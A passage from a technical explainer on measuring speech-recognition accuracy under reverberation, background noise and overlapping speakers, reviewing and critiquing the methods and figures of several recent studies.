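5. Scale the result to the level of the clean file.
6. Transcribe all versions with the same settings, and report the clean WER, the reverberant WER and the paired increase for each bin.

Simulated responses let a tester cover thousands of combinations of room and distance, but they simplify the acoustics. Goswami notes that a simulation may miss uneven surface materials and the way sound bends around irregular objects, among other things. A tester needs recordings from real rooms to find out how much these omissions matter.

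Misalignment between the clean and reverberant files can cause errors that look like an effect of reverberation. Sound takes about 12 milliseconds to travel four metres, and the file of a measured room impulse response may contain a much longer silence before the direct sound. If a script leaves that delay in and then cuts the reverberant file to the length of the clean one, the last word loses its ending, which can cause deletion errors.

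Convolution also changes the loudness. Scaling the finished recording corrects this without affecting the DRR, since the direct sound and the reflections change by the same factor. Loudness may not matter much for a robust recogniser. Goswami brought 500 reverberant recordings to a common level and measured a WER of 8.00%, against 7.70% for the full set of 1,500 at their original levels. The 95% interval for the smaller set ran from 6.57% to 9.58%, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Scoring the same 500 recordings with and without the level adjustment would have been a more sensitive test.

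A quick way to find faults is to run the whole procedure with an artificial impulse response made of a 1 followed by zeros. Convolution with it returns the original speech, so the WER should match the clean score. If it doesn't, something other than reverberation is causing errors.

Goswami sorted utterances into bins with RT60 edges every 0.2 seconds from 0.2 to 1.2, and DRR edges every 5 dB from −10 to 15. Each utterance had one randomly chosen impulse response, so different bins contain different sentences. Putting every utterance in every bin takes more computing time but removes that source of variation. Sorting by both measures at once also helps. If responses with a long RT60 also tend to have a low DRR, errors caused by distance will look like effects of decay time in a table sorted by RT60 alone.

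Goswami's bootstrap resampled single utterances instead of whole speakers, so the published confidence intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. When a test covers many rooms, the bootstrap can resample whole rooms, just as it can whole speakers.

### How much a simulated room costs

Goswami tested the small version of Whisper on 1,500 pairs of clean and reverberant speech samples. The WER was 5.20% on clean speech and 7.70% on reverberant speech. The paired increase was 2.50 percentage points (95% interval 2.06 to 2.98), or 48% in relative terms.

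Within that average, the WER rose steadily with the RT60, from about 6% between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds to about 10% between 1.0 and 1.2 seconds. This fits the slower decay of the reverberant tail, which falls 40 dB in 200 milliseconds when the RT60 is 0.3 seconds, the middle of the lowest bin, but only 11 dB when it is 1.1 seconds, the middle of the highest. The WER also fell as the DRR rose. The effect was strongest below 0 dB, and above 10 dB the WER was close to the clean score. The WER was highest in rooms with both a long RT60 and a low DRR.

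The 2.50-point penalty depends as much on the collection of impulse responses as on Whisper. Half of the recordings in the collection have an RT60 of 0.36 seconds or less. Impulse responses from echoing stairwells would have produced a larger penalty for the same model.

Goswami also looked at the 25 utterances with the highest error rates. They were concentrated at RT60s above 0.8 seconds and DRRs below −5 dB. In a sample of eight, Whisper confused similar consonants, for example writing "bad" for "bat", and dropped unstressed words such as "the" and "to". These are quiet sounds next to louder ones, where a reverberant tail should cause the most errors. But the sample is small, and two of the eight reference texts contained broken-off words or other disfluencies that are hard to recognise even in clean audio.

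### The odd clean scores in Whisper-RIR-Mega

*Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026) compares five versions of Whisper of different sizes. Goswami paired 2,000 LibriSpeech utterances with one impulse response each and added no noise. He tested the models on 1,600 of the pairs and kept the other 400 for validation, balancing the two sets by RT60.

| Whisper version | WER, clean to reverberant | Increase | CER, clean to reverberant | Increase |
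|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 54.88% to 70.38% | 15.50 | 3.72% to 7.52% | 3.80 |
| Base | 46.50% to 57.94% | 11.44 | 3.08% to 4.88% | 1.80 |
| Small | 35.88% to 43.31% | 7.44 | 2.05% to 3.04% | 0.99 |
| Medium | 30.06% to 36.00% | 5.94 | 1.90% to 2.38% | 0.48 |
| Large-v3 | 29.00% to 31.31% | 2.31 | 3.07% to 4.51% | 1.44 |

The reported penalties run from 2.31 points for large-v3 to 15.50 for tiny, and Goswami concludes that larger models are more robust to reverberation.

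However, the clean WERs are far too high. The speech comes from the easy part of LibriSpeech, on which Whisper large-v3 normally gets 2% to 3% of the words wrong. Whisper small had a clean WER of 5.20% in Goswami's other study but 35.88% in this one. The third version of the paper, dated 15 March 2026, contains these figures without an explanation. The character error rates look normal, though.

All ten values in the WER column are multiples of 1/1,600, apart from rounding. For example, 29.00% is 464 out of 1,600, and 31.31% is 501 out of 1,600. This suggests that the values are not real WERs, which would be calculated by dividing by the number of words, here tens of thousands. About one in six values would fit this pattern by chance, so the odds against all ten fitting it are roughly 90 million to one. Only two of the ten character error rates fit it, about as many as expected by chance.

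The column therefore looks like the share of utterances with at least one error. A script can produce this by accident if it passes each sentence to the scoring program as one long word, because any difference then makes the whole "word" wrong. If the column does show this share, 29% would be unremarkable, because with a true WER of 2% and errors spread evenly, a 20-word sentence has a 33% chance of containing at least one error.

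If this is right, the penalties are not increases in WER and cannot be compared with the 2.50 points from the other study. They would mean that the number of sentences with at least one error rose by 37 for large-v3 and by 248 for tiny. Such a count also misses errors that reverberation adds to sentences that already had one. For example, a sentence with one error in the clean version and six in the reverberant version adds nothing to the penalty. The count misses the most for tiny, which already had an error in 55% of its clean sentences.

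The conclusion about model size is also weaker than it looks. When errors are counted in characters, medium has the smallest penalty, and large-v3 has a larger one than small. Large-v3 may have transcribed a few recordings very badly, which would add many wrong characters but few faulty sentences. Both columns still show that reverberation hurt all five models and hurt tiny the most.

Goswami describes the impulse responses as real and measured, but elsewhere in the same paper calls their source, RIR-Mega, a simulated collection. *RIR-Mega-Speech* also describes RIR-Mega as simulated, so the benchmark should count as a test of simulated rooms.

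### Comparing reverberation with noise

In *REMORA*, Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026) compared how much reverberation and noise harm transcription in a memory assistant, a program that records conversations and later answers questions about them for people with memory loss. They again used LibriSpeech, adding either recorded noise or synthetic reverberation with an RT60 of 0.35 seconds.

| Condition | Utterances | WER | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions |
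|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,249 | 5.70% | 5.36% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| Noise at 20 dB SNR | 1,319 | 7.24% | 6.77% | 0.20% | 0.26% |
| Noise at 10 dB SNR | 1,288 | 9.29% | 8.67% | 0.20% | 0.42% |
| Noise at 5 dB SNR | 672 | 10.58% | 9.85% | 0.27% | 0.46% |
| Reverberation | 920 | 10.03% | 9.31% | 0.33% | 0.40% |

The WER was 10.03% with reverberation and no added noise, slightly above the 9.29% with noise at 10 dB. Jawaid and colleagues argue that developers of such assistants should test with reverberation as well as noise.

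They also point out that the recogniser hardly ever left words out, and that almost all of its errors in noise were substitutions. For a memory assistant, a substitution is worse than a gap, because the wrong word enters the stored record as if someone had said it, and later searches will use it as evidence. This warning is sound, but substitutions made up about the same share of the errors on clean speech (94%) as in noise and in reverberation (about 93%). Noise and reverberation produced more errors of the kind this recogniser already made. Other recognisers fail differently; Zoom's dropped more than a quarter of the words in one set of whispered recordings.

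The ranking of reverberation above 10 dB noise is much less certain than it appears in the table. Jawaid and colleagues planned to transcribe 19,175 recordings across all conditions but finished 8,171. For each condition, they used a different number of utterances from the same set of 2,620, taken consecutively rather than at random. LibriSpeech groups its utterances by speaker, so conditions with different numbers of utterances can include different speakers.

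WER depends heavily on the speaker. On the harder part of LibriSpeech, with no added noise or reverberation, the same recogniser had a WER of 12.33%, which is higher than in any condition in the table. A few difficult voices could easily account for the 0.74-point difference between reverberation and noise. Jawaid and colleagues say that their exact rates are not precise, but they trust the ordering of the conditions. That ordering is believable for the noise levels, because it follows the amount of noise, but not for reverberation and noise, whose results are too close. They have published the error counts for every utterance, so anyone can repeat the comparison on the utterances that both conditions share.

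A strong reverberant tail with a short RT60 can do more harm than a faint tail with a long one, so a short RT60 does not guarantee that reverberation is "mild". Whisper small scored about 6% in the bin of Goswami's study that covers a short RT60 of 0.35 seconds, less than a point above its overall clean score. In *REMORA*, the same RT60 added more than four points. The recognisers and recordings differ, but the strength of the reflections may differ too. Jawaid and colleagues created the reverberation with a smoothly decaying response and a "wet mix" of 0.6, which sets how much of the output is reverberant, and they do not report the DRR.

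Neither result shows how noise and reverberation compare in general, because any such comparison holds only for one kind of noise at one level and one kind of room at one distance. In Goswami's study, adding white noise at 10 to 15 dB to the reverberant speech raised the WER from 8.00% to 30.95%, a far larger increase than reverberation alone had caused. Jawaid and colleagues recommend testing with overlapping speakers, but none of their transcription tests included a second speaker.

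### Sound that outlasts its word

Convolution moves sound later in the recording, which can spoil tests that depend on timing. Lebryk and colleagues encountered this problem in their study of models that reproduce the errors in public reference texts. In one test, they silenced a spoken number, such as the "50" in a remark about 50 experts, and checked whether the model still wrote it. A model that writes the number on dry speech must be getting it from something other than the sound of the word.

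They repeated their tests under reverberation, using measured impulse responses in three ranges of RT60, and reported results for the middle range (0.45 to 0.7 seconds, with a median of 0.52). They cut each reverberant recording to the length of the original and matched its energy to the original's.

Lebryk and colleagues caution that reverberation can carry part of a silenced word past the silent stretch. They extended the silence by 120 milliseconds on each side of the word to allow for inaccurate timing, but with an RT60 of 0.52 seconds, reverberant sound falls only about 14 dB in that time. If the word is silenced in a recording that is already reverberant, the end of "fifty" is still faintly present when the sound comes back, and a model that writes "50" may have recognised what was left of the word. They therefore treat the results for silenced numbers as weaker evidence under reverberation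 than under noise.

A tester who silences the word before convolving the dry recording, rather than after, also removes the word's reflections. The gap then contains the tail of the words before it, as a pause in a real room would. This order is impossible with speech recorded in a room, because the recording already contains the reflections.

A second problem affects their main test, which counts how often a model copies a known error from the reference text. Strong reverberation raises the WER of some models, so a model may stop copying an error only because it can no longer recognize the sentence. This problem hardly affects the result for Cohere's model, which still reproduced 26% of the errors with reverberation, compared with 29% on the original recordings and 29% with noise.

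Lebryk and colleagues name Whisper-RIR-Mega among the benchmarks that this behaviour might affect, since it adds reverberation to public recordings that developers may have tuned their models on. Its published results are probably not much affected, because Whisper large-v3 copied only 2% of the reference errors in Lebryk and colleagues' tests. The risk is greater for other models submitted to the benchmark's public leaderboard. A tester can reduce it by adding reverberation to recordings that have never been public.

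## Measuring the effect of background noise

A noise test works like a reverberation test, except that the tester adds noise to the dry recordings instead of a room's reflections. Adding noise is simpler than convolution, but two recordings labelled "10 dB" can differ greatly in how much of the speech remains audible.

### Mixing speech and noise

The mixture is x + αn, where x is the speech, n is the noise and α sets how loud the noise is. For a target signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of s decibels, Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, use the factor

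α = ‖x‖ ÷ (‖n‖ · 10^(s/20))

Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values in the speech recording, and ‖n‖ is the same quantity for the noise. The formula divides s by 20 rather than 10 because it works with amplitudes, and energy grows with the square of the amplitude.

Suppose the speech has an average level of 0.10 (the square root of its mean squared value), the noise has a level of 0.05, and the tester wants 10 dB. Since 10^(10/20) is 3.16,

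α = 0.10 ÷ (0.05 × 3.16) = 0.63

The scaled noise has a level of 0.032 and a tenth of the energy of the speech. For 0 dB, the factor would be 2, which would raise the noise to the level of the speech.

Average levels can replace the two sums only if the files are equally long, so a script should cut the noise to the length of the speech before measuring it. If it measures a noise file four times as long as the speech and then uses a quarter of it, ‖n‖ comes out twice as large as it should. The noise is then 6 dB too quiet, and a test labelled 10 dB is actually at 16 dB.

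Loud noise can also push the mixture past the largest value the file can hold. The program then clips the peaks, which adds distortion separate from the noise. Turning down the whole mixture prevents this and leaves the SNR unchanged. For a paired comparison, the tester keeps the same utterance and noise excerpt at every level and changes only α, as Javadi and colleagues do.

People raise their voices and speak differently when they have to talk over noise, and mixing noise into speech recorded in quiet cannot reproduce this effect.

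### Pauses and bursts

The formula covers the whole recording, including the pauses, so the SNR while the person is talking is higher than the label. With steady noise, the difference is 10 · log₁₀(1 ÷ p), where p is the share of the recording that contains speech.

| Share of the recording with speech | SNR during speech when the label is 10 dB |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 dB |
| 80% | 11 dB |
| 50% | 13 dB |
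| 25% | 16 dB |

Silence at the end of a file therefore makes the test easier without changing its label. Saini and colleagues avoid this by measuring only while the target speaker talks.

An SNR measured over a whole utterance understates how loud a short burst of noise is. If a dog barks for one second during ten seconds of continuous speech, all the noise energy is in that second. An utterance labeled 10 dB then has an SNR of 0 dB during the bark and no noise in the other nine seconds, whereas with a fan it would stay at 10 dB throughout. The bark may make two or three words unrecognizable and leave the rest unaffected, or do little harm if it falls in a pause. A tester who uses such noises needs several noise excerpts per utterance so that the result doesn't depend on where one bark falls.

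The true SNR of speech recorded in a noisy place is unknown, because the speech and the noise were never recorded separately. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which presents recognisers for more than 1,600 languages, uses a second model to estimate the noise level from the recording alone, then plots the character error rate against that estimate. Error rates were higher for noisier recordings, though the recognisers performed well in moderate noise. This is weaker evidence than a paired test, because noisy recordings may also have different speakers and worse microphones, and the noise level is itself an estimate.

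### Why noises with the same SNR do different damage

Oído is a family of recognisers small enough to run on a five-dollar microcontroller. *Oído* (2026) tested it on 300 LibriSpeech utterances mixed with noise recorded in real places, and with babble made from four other LibriSpeech speakers. The table gives the word error rate (WER) for the most accurate version of Oído and the smallest English version of Whisper.

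| Noise | Oído, 10 dB | Oído, 5 dB | Whisper tiny, 10 dB | Whisper tiny, 5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2.6% | 2.7% | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Kitchen | 3.0% | 3.3% | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| Living room | 3.2% | 4.2% | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| Cafeteria | 3.9% | 7.2% | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| Four-talker babble | 8.4% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 35.9% |

The clean scores were 2.5% and 5.6%. At 5 dB, car noise added 0.2 points to Oído's error rate and babble added 23.4. The noises ranked in the same order of difficulty for all six recognisers at 5 dB. All six also made more errors in babble at 10 dB than in cafeteria noise at 5 dB, even though the cafeteria noise had about three times as much energy relative to the speech. The models are all small and the test used only 300 utterances, but differences this large and consistent are unlikely to be due to chance.

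The effect of noise at a given SNR depends largely on where the noise falls in the spectrogram. Suppose a moment of speech has energies of 100, 44, 12 and 4 in four frequency bands, for a total of 160, and the noise has a total energy of 40. The SNR is 6 dB however the noise is spread. If the noise is a hum entirely in the lowest band, the speech is still 4 dB stronger there, and the other three bands are free of noise. If the noise is spread evenly, with 10 in each band, the speech is barely stronger than the noise in the third band and 4 dB weaker in the fourth, which might contain the only evidence of an "s".

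Noise inside a moving car is mostly a low rumble, similar to a hum. White noise has the same energy at every frequency and covers the faint high sounds of consonants, which may be why it reduced recognition accuracy so much in Goswami's study of reverberant speech. Babble has its energy in the same frequency bands as the target speech and rises and falls at the pace of syllables.

*Speech recognition in adverse conditions* (Katkov, Liotta and Vietti, 2026) measures this with the glimpse proportion, the share of the speech that remains locally audible. A common rule counts a patch of the spectrogram as audible if the speech there is at least 3 dB stronger than the noise. In the example with four bands, the hum leaves all four audible and the evenly spread noise leaves two. Katkov and colleagues tested white noise and recordings of offices, cafés and traffic, and used the glimpse proportion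 to interpret failures in extreme noise. If almost none of the speech is audible, a high error rate is due more to the recording than to the recogniser.

Noise can also quieten briefly, as when traffic fades or music drops between beats, so some words come through almost clean. But music also contains sustained tones that resemble the bright stripes of vowels in a spectrogram, and songs contain words. Parts of four-talker babble are intelligible too. The WERs in the table do not separate words that the babble masked from words that the recogniser transcribed from the babble.

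Adding a language model to another version of Oído lowered its WER from 27.6% to 24.7% in babble at 5 dB, and from 3.5% to 3.3% on clean speech. The language model had more errors to correct in noise, but a lower WER does not mean that the remaining errors are easier to spot.

*Effects of automotive microphone frequency response characteristics and noise conditions on speech* (2025) found that noise type was the main cause of differences in WER in car cabins. The microphone's frequency response, which describes how strongly it picks up each frequency, had no detectable effect. The researchers suggest that the recogniser may be robust to such changes, or that its developers may have trained it on the speech used in the test, which would hide the microphone's effect.

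### From Speech Robust Bench to current models

In 2024, few benchmarks covered many kinds of degraded speech. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) has 114 test scenarios, including noise, echoes, sped-up speech and deliberate attacks. It tests environmental noise by mixing recordings from four public collections with clean speech at 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB.

Their basic measure is the absolute increase in WER. To average over different kinds of damage, they divide each increase by the estimated drop in sound quality, so an error in a lightly damaged recording counts for more than one in a badly damaged recording. The resulting penalties are comparable only with each other and are not percentage points.

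| Recogniser | Clean WER | Penalty for environmental noise | Average penalty, attacks excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 3.1 | 13.0 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9% | 4.2 | 15.0 |
| Whisper medium | 7.9% | 2.8 | 15.4 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0% | 4.4 | 17.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 19.0 | 42.4 |

NVIDIA's Canary led the Open ASR Leaderboard at the time but ranked only fifth on average in Speech Robust Bench, behind Whisper large-v2 in first place. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that the leaderboard is a less rigorous test of robustness. But noise contributed little to the reversal. Canary's noise penalty was only 1.3 above Whisper's, while the gaps for special effects and room acoustics were 12.2 and 10.8. The older wav2vec 2.0 shows more clearly that clean WER can be a poor guide to performance in noise. Its clean WER was less than two points above Whisper's,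 but its noise penalty was six times as large.

An SNR of 10 dB is no longer a hard test for strong recognisers on clearly read English. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents NVIDIA's Audex, a language model that handles text and audio, and compares it with other recent models on noisy LibriSpeech recordings. At an SNR of 100 dB, the noise is negligible.

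| Recogniser | 100 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 1.26% | 1.49% | 1.74% | 2.75% | 7.43% |
| Voxtral Small | 1.59% | 1.87% | 2.20% | 3.68% | 8.39% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.97% | 2.27% | 2.72% | 4.24% | 9.30% |
| Audex 30B | 1.34% | 1.67% | 2.01% | 3.26% | 9.37% |
| Parakeet TDT v3 | 1.92% | 2.15% | 2.62% | 4.82% | 12.21% |
| Canary 1B v2 | 2.18% | 2.29% | 2.80% | 5.08% | 19.38% |

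At 10 dB, noise had raised Canary's error rate by 0.11 points and Whisper's by 0.30, so Canary looked slightly more robust. At −5 dB, where the noise has about three times the energy of the speech, the increases were 17.2 points for Canary and 7.3 for Whisper. A test that stops at 10 dB would miss this difference. Step-Audio R1.1 and Canary Qwen, which are not in the table, unexpectedly did worse at 10 dB than at 5 dB (3.55% against 2.74% for Step-Audio R1.1). A few badly failed clips could explain this, so anyone quoting those scores should check the transcripts first.

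Error rates are not this low in every noisy setting. *RSA-Bench* (2026) builds scenes by adding up to four noise sources to the speech. In one scene, Qwen3-Omni's WER rose from 1.72% without noise to 5.70% with one source, 48.41% with two and 557.20% with four. At 557%, the transcripts must contain more than four inserted words for every word spoken. Step-Audio 2 reached 66.67% in the same scene. The number of sources isn't an SNR, so these results can't be compared directly with those of Kong and colleagues. Some models also had a WER above 20% without noise, which makes their scores with noise hard to interpret.

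WER can be much higher even without noise in languages with less training data. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) trained the smallest version of Whisper further on clean Javanese speech and measured a WER of 60.43% without noise. The WER rose to 148.93% at −10 dB, then fell to 121.82% at −20 dB. An empty transcript has a WER of 100%, so the fall towards 100% can mean that the recogniser invented fewer words, even though it did not get better at recognising speech.

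A version trained on noisy speech had a lower error rate at 0 dB (90.94% against 101.47%), but did slightly worse at 10 dB and nearly five points worse on clean speech. Noise training had a clearer benefit for Oído. A streaming version, tested on whole utterances, had an average error rate of 8.9% before this training and 6.2% after it, across one clean condition and 13 noisy or reverberant ones. Because developers often train on public noise collections, a tester should include noises from other sources. MUSAN, one of the collections used to train Oído, is also among those Shah and colleagues used for testing.

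### The speech reception threshold

A WER measured at a fixed SNR depends on which SNR the tester chose. Hearing clinics instead measure the speech reception threshold (SRT), the SNR at which a listener recognises half of the words. A lower SRT is better. If a recogniser gets 70% of the words right at −4 dB and 40% at −7 dB, linear interpolation gives an SRT of −6 dB. The share of words recognised doesn't include insertions, so the SRT is not quite the SNR at which the WER is 50%.

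Clinics often use matrix sentences, such as "Peter sells nine green chairs", which follow a fixed pattern and draw each word from a short list. Any name can go with any verb, number or object, so listeners can't guess a missed word from the others. The test program makes the next sentence harder after a good answer and easier after a poor one, until the listener's score settles near 50%. *Reproduction of Simulated Acoustics Scenes Using Acoustics Room Transformer for speech intelligibility* (2026) tested ten listeners this way in two simulated rooms. Each listener did the test twice in every condition, and the researchers averaged the two thresholds.

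Hoffner and colleagues applied the method to Whisper and compared the result with human hearing. With unpredictable American English sentences and no room effects, the largest Whisper model's threshold matched that of a person with mild hearing loss. With German sentences, its threshold was 4.9 dB worse, so the speech needed about three times as much energy relative to the noise for the same share of correct words.

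They also tested German speech in simulated spaces with reverberation and with noise from a particular direction. In reverberant rooms, the gap between Whisper and human listeners was at least 5.9 dB, or nearly four times the speech energy. Part of this gap may come from the language rather than the room. Another part may come from Whisper using a single audio channel, while people have two ears, which help them separate a voice from noise in another direction.

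Hoffner and colleagues extrapolate from the difference between the languages to estimate that the same model could outperform people with normal hearing on American English in a space without reflections. This estimate fits poorly with the mild hearing loss they measured directly on unpredictable English sentences. The firmer result is that Whisper's disadvantage was large for German in reverberant rooms.

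Katkov and colleagues seem to have found the opposite effect of language, since their recognisers were more stable in German and Italian than in English. They suggest that the more regular spelling of German and Italian may help. Both results can be right, because stability describes how much performance changes as conditions worsen, while the threshold describes how much noise a recogniser can tolerate. The studies also used different sentences and models.

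### A separate threshold for every recording

Transcribing half the words correctly is not enough for most products, and an average threshold hides the differences between recordings. Javadi and colleagues at Apple and the University of California San Diego measured a threshold for every combination of utterance and noise. This threshold, the critical SNR, is the lowest SNR at which a given model's WER is no higher than a chosen limit. They tested three language models that take audio as input (Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and MOSS-Audio) on LibriSpeech with added noise or music, sometimes in simulated rooms.

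They find the threshold by binary search between −20 and 30 dB. For a limit of 10%, the program mixes the recording at the midpoint, 5 dB, and scores the model's transcript. If the WER is 10% or less, the threshold must be at 5 dB or below, so the program tries −7.5 dB next. Otherwise it tries 17.5 dB. Each step halves the remaining range, and seven steps narrow it to less than half a decibel. The researchers repeat the search for limits of 0% and 30%. The three thresholds divide the scale into four classes:

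- reliable, with no errors
- minor degradation, with a WER up to 10%
- moderate degradation, above 10% and up to 30%
- severe degradation, above 30%

The search assumes that errors decrease as the SNR rises. This is true on average but not for every recording, because a small change in noise can turn a correctly recognized word into an error, or the reverse.

For Qwen2-Audio, the critical SNR for a 10% WER varied so widely within each of three groups (background noise, noise with reverberation, and music) that no fixed SNR separates usable recordings from unusable ones. The group averages also differed. Some of the spread within groups probably comes from how the study measures SNR. Its formula includes pauses, so in steady noise, the SNRs of two utterances that contain speech for 90% and 50% of their length differ by 2.6 dB because of the pauses alone.

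The critical SNR also depends on the model. When the researchers trained a predictor of MOSS-Audio's errors on data labelled with Phi-4's thresholds, the predictor was 12.9 percentage points less accurate than with MOSS-Audio's own thresholds. They then used 5% of the recordings to measure the typical difference between the two models' thresholds at each limit. Shifting all of Phi-4's thresholds by that difference reduced the loss to 2.1 points. Much of the difference between these models is therefore a fairly constant offset in decibels.

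### Whether a model can tell that its transcript is unreliable

A product could prompt the user to repeat a request if it could detect that the transcript was likely to be wrong. The simplest way to detect this is to ask the model. Javadi and colleagues mixed speech with noise at −20 to 20 dB, had the model transcribe each recording, and asked it in a separate yes-or-no question whether its transcript would be free of errors.

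The model was overconfident, often answering yes for recordings on which its actual WER was high. The researchers then gave it two example recordings, one that it could transcribe perfectly and one at the edge of the severe class, and took the majority of five answers. This helped only modestly. The strict definition of "reliable", under which one wrong word makes a yes incorrect, cannot explain the yes answers on badly garbled recordings.

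The model's encoder held better information than its answers did. Javadi and colleagues trained a small predictor on the encoder's vectors without changing the model. The predictor gives each vector a weight, adds up the weighted vectors and assigns the total to one of the four classes. It runs before the model writes any text. For Qwen2-Audio, it has 0.33 million adjustable values, compared with 637 million in the encoder.

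The main score is macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines precision, the share of the predictor's choices of that class that were correct, with recall, the share of actual members that it found:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the four classes' F1 scores, so each class counts equally. The table shows Qwen2-Audio's results on held-out recordings from the same collections as the training data, then on speech, noise and rooms from new collections.

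| Prediction based on | Same collections | New collections |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal SNR | 57.93 | 51.59 |
| SQUIM, an automatic estimate of intelligibility | 57.52 | 55.04 |
| Average probability of the tokens in the transcript | 66.23 | 66.16 |
| Fe-WER, a model that estimates WER from audio and transcript | 70.77 | 64.67 |
| Vectors from the model's own encoder | 81.10 | 78.09 |

The nominal SNR did poorly even though the researchers knew its exact value, which is never available to a product in use. The comparison somewhat favours the encoder predictor, because it learned a flexible rule from labelled examples while the SNR baseline had only three cut-off points. Fe-WER is a fairer comparison because the researchers trained it on the same data, and it still scored more than ten points lower than the encoder predictor.

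The predictor also beat every alternative for Phi-4 and MOSS-Audio, but the margin varied. For Phi-4 it scored 87.01, against 81.93 for a measure of the model's uncertainty about each token. A developer who can generate the transcript first would therefore gain less from the predictor with Phi-4 than with Qwen2-Audio. For all three models, the predictor identified at least 98.6% of the reliable recordings, so users would rarely have to repeat a request that the model could transcribe perfectly.

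These scores cover only recordings that passed a filter. The researchers removed a combination of utterance and noise if the WER was 5% or more on the clean recording or with reverberation alone, if two thresholds were less than 1 dB apart, or if the thresholds were in the wrong order. The filter kept 83.3% of the combinations for Qwen2-Audio, 88.1% for Phi-4 and 79.7% for MOSS-Audio. The scores therefore leave out speakers and rooms that cause many errors even without noise, and recordings on which the model goes from good to bad within a decibel.

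The 1 dB rule should also exclude short commands. A WER above zero but no higher than 10% requires at least ten words, because one error in nine words is 11%. For recordings with fewer than ten words, such as the seven-word command "Turn the heat down in the kitchen", the thresholds for 0% and 10% are identical, so the rule removes them.

The researchers also excluded any remaining recordings whose SNR was within a small margin of a class boundary, where the correct class is hardest to determine. They applied the same procedure to the new collections, so the score of 78.09 applies to unfamiliar voices and noises but not to the kinds of recordings the filter removed.

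## Measuring the effect of two people speaking at once

A tester can add a second voice to a recording with the same formula used to add noise, but has to score the result differently because the recording now has two correct transcripts and most recognisers produce only one.

### Two voices and one line of text

Suppose Ana says "set the timer for ten minutes" while Ben says "the chicken needs an hour". A recogniser with one output stream gets Ana's sentence right if it follows her throughout. If it switches to Ben partway through, it might write "set the timer for an hour". If it mixes the voices, it might write something like "set the chicken for ten hour". Switching could do the most harm here, because the transcript reads like an ordinary request that neither person made.

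Even a recogniser that identified every word would have no single correct way to write them all on one line. Each speaker's words have to stay in order, but words from the two speakers can alternate in any pattern. As Wiesner, Cornell and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Overlapped Speech with Shuffles*, point out, M words from one speaker and N from the other can combine in

(M + N)! ÷ (M! · N!)

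different orders. Ana's six words and Ben's five have 462 possible orders, and two ten-word sentences have 184,756. Ordinary training data pairs each recording with one speaker's text, so it doesn't teach a recogniser which order to choose.

Developers can get around this by fixing the order in advance. Wiesner and colleagues describe serialized output training, in which the recogniser is trained either to write all of one speaker's words before the other's or to sort everyone's words by start time. Developers can also give the network a separate output for each speaker, but then they have to set a maximum number of speakers. Without such measures, a conventional system can at best transcribe the dominant speaker, according to *Lightweight Target-Speaker-Based Overlap Transcription for Practical Streaming ASR* (2025).

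### Mixing two utterances

The two main settings in a two-speaker test are the level difference and the overlap ratio. The level difference, or signal-to-interference ratio (SIR), is the ratio of one voice's energy to the other's, in decibels. The overlap ratio measures how much of the speech overlaps. *Dynamic Slimmable Networks for Efficient Speech Separation* (2025) defines it as the duration of the overlap divided by the duration of the shorter utterance, excluding silence at either end.

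Other studies divide the overlap by a different duration, so an overlap ratio means little unless the tester also defines it. For example, if a four-second utterance and a six-second one overlap for two seconds, the overlap is 50% of the shorter utterance, 33% of the longer one and 25% of the eight-second recording.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose pairs of utterances by different speakers, including some pairs with similar voices, and trim the silence at both ends.
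2. Set the SIR with the formula for mixing noise, using the second voice in place of the noise.
3. Delay the second utterance until the overlap has the chosen length. In the example, if the four-second utterance comes first, the other starts at two seconds.
4. Make a comparison version in which the second utterance starts after the first has ended.
5. Repeat with the levels swapped, so that each speaker is the louder one in half of the mixtures.
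6. Transcribe every version, and score it against each speaker's own reference text.

The mixture and the comparison version contain the same speakers and words, so they form a paired test. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) uses a similar design, removing the pause between two utterances and making them overlap by 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 seconds. With a one-second overlap, the WER of a system built on Whisper small rose from 33.8% to 47.2%.

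Deletions, where the system leaves out a word, rose even more, from 12.1% to 28.2%, so all other errors together fell from 21.7% to 19.0%. A test that counted only wrong or invented words would have shown a slight improvement.

Mixtures give a tester exact control, but they lack the timing of a real conversation, in which people interrupt at particular moments or stop talking to let the other person finish.

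### Loudness, similar voices and short replies

In *Sommelier*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) mixed pairs of LibriSpeech utterances at three levels and three overlap ratios, making 900 mixtures. The table shows the WER for complete overlap. Speaker 2 is quieter at 5 and 10 dB.

| Level difference | Speaker 1 | Speaker 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 53.5% | 44.4% | 48.9% |
| 5 dB | 13.6% | 91.3% | 52.5% |
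| 10 dB | 9.6% | 92.3% | 51.0% |

Without a second voice, the WER on the same utterances was between 3.9% and 5.8%. The level difference between the two speakers had a large effect on their separate scores. With a difference of only 5 dB, the recogniser transcribed most of the louder speaker's words correctly and almost none of the quieter speaker's. Jung and colleagues conclude that the level difference has little effect, but they base this on the average WER, which stays near 50% because the louder speaker's gain cancels the quieter speaker's loss. Separating the voices before recognition brought the quieter speaker's WER at 10 dB down to 19.3%, which shows that much of that speech was recoverable from the recording.

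The result at 0 dB is harder to interpret. The recogniser may have followed one voice in about half the clips and the other voice in the rest, or it may have mixed the two in every clip. Either would give an average WER near 50%. Scores for individual clips would show which happened, since following one voice produces WERs near 5% or 95%, and mixing produces many in between.

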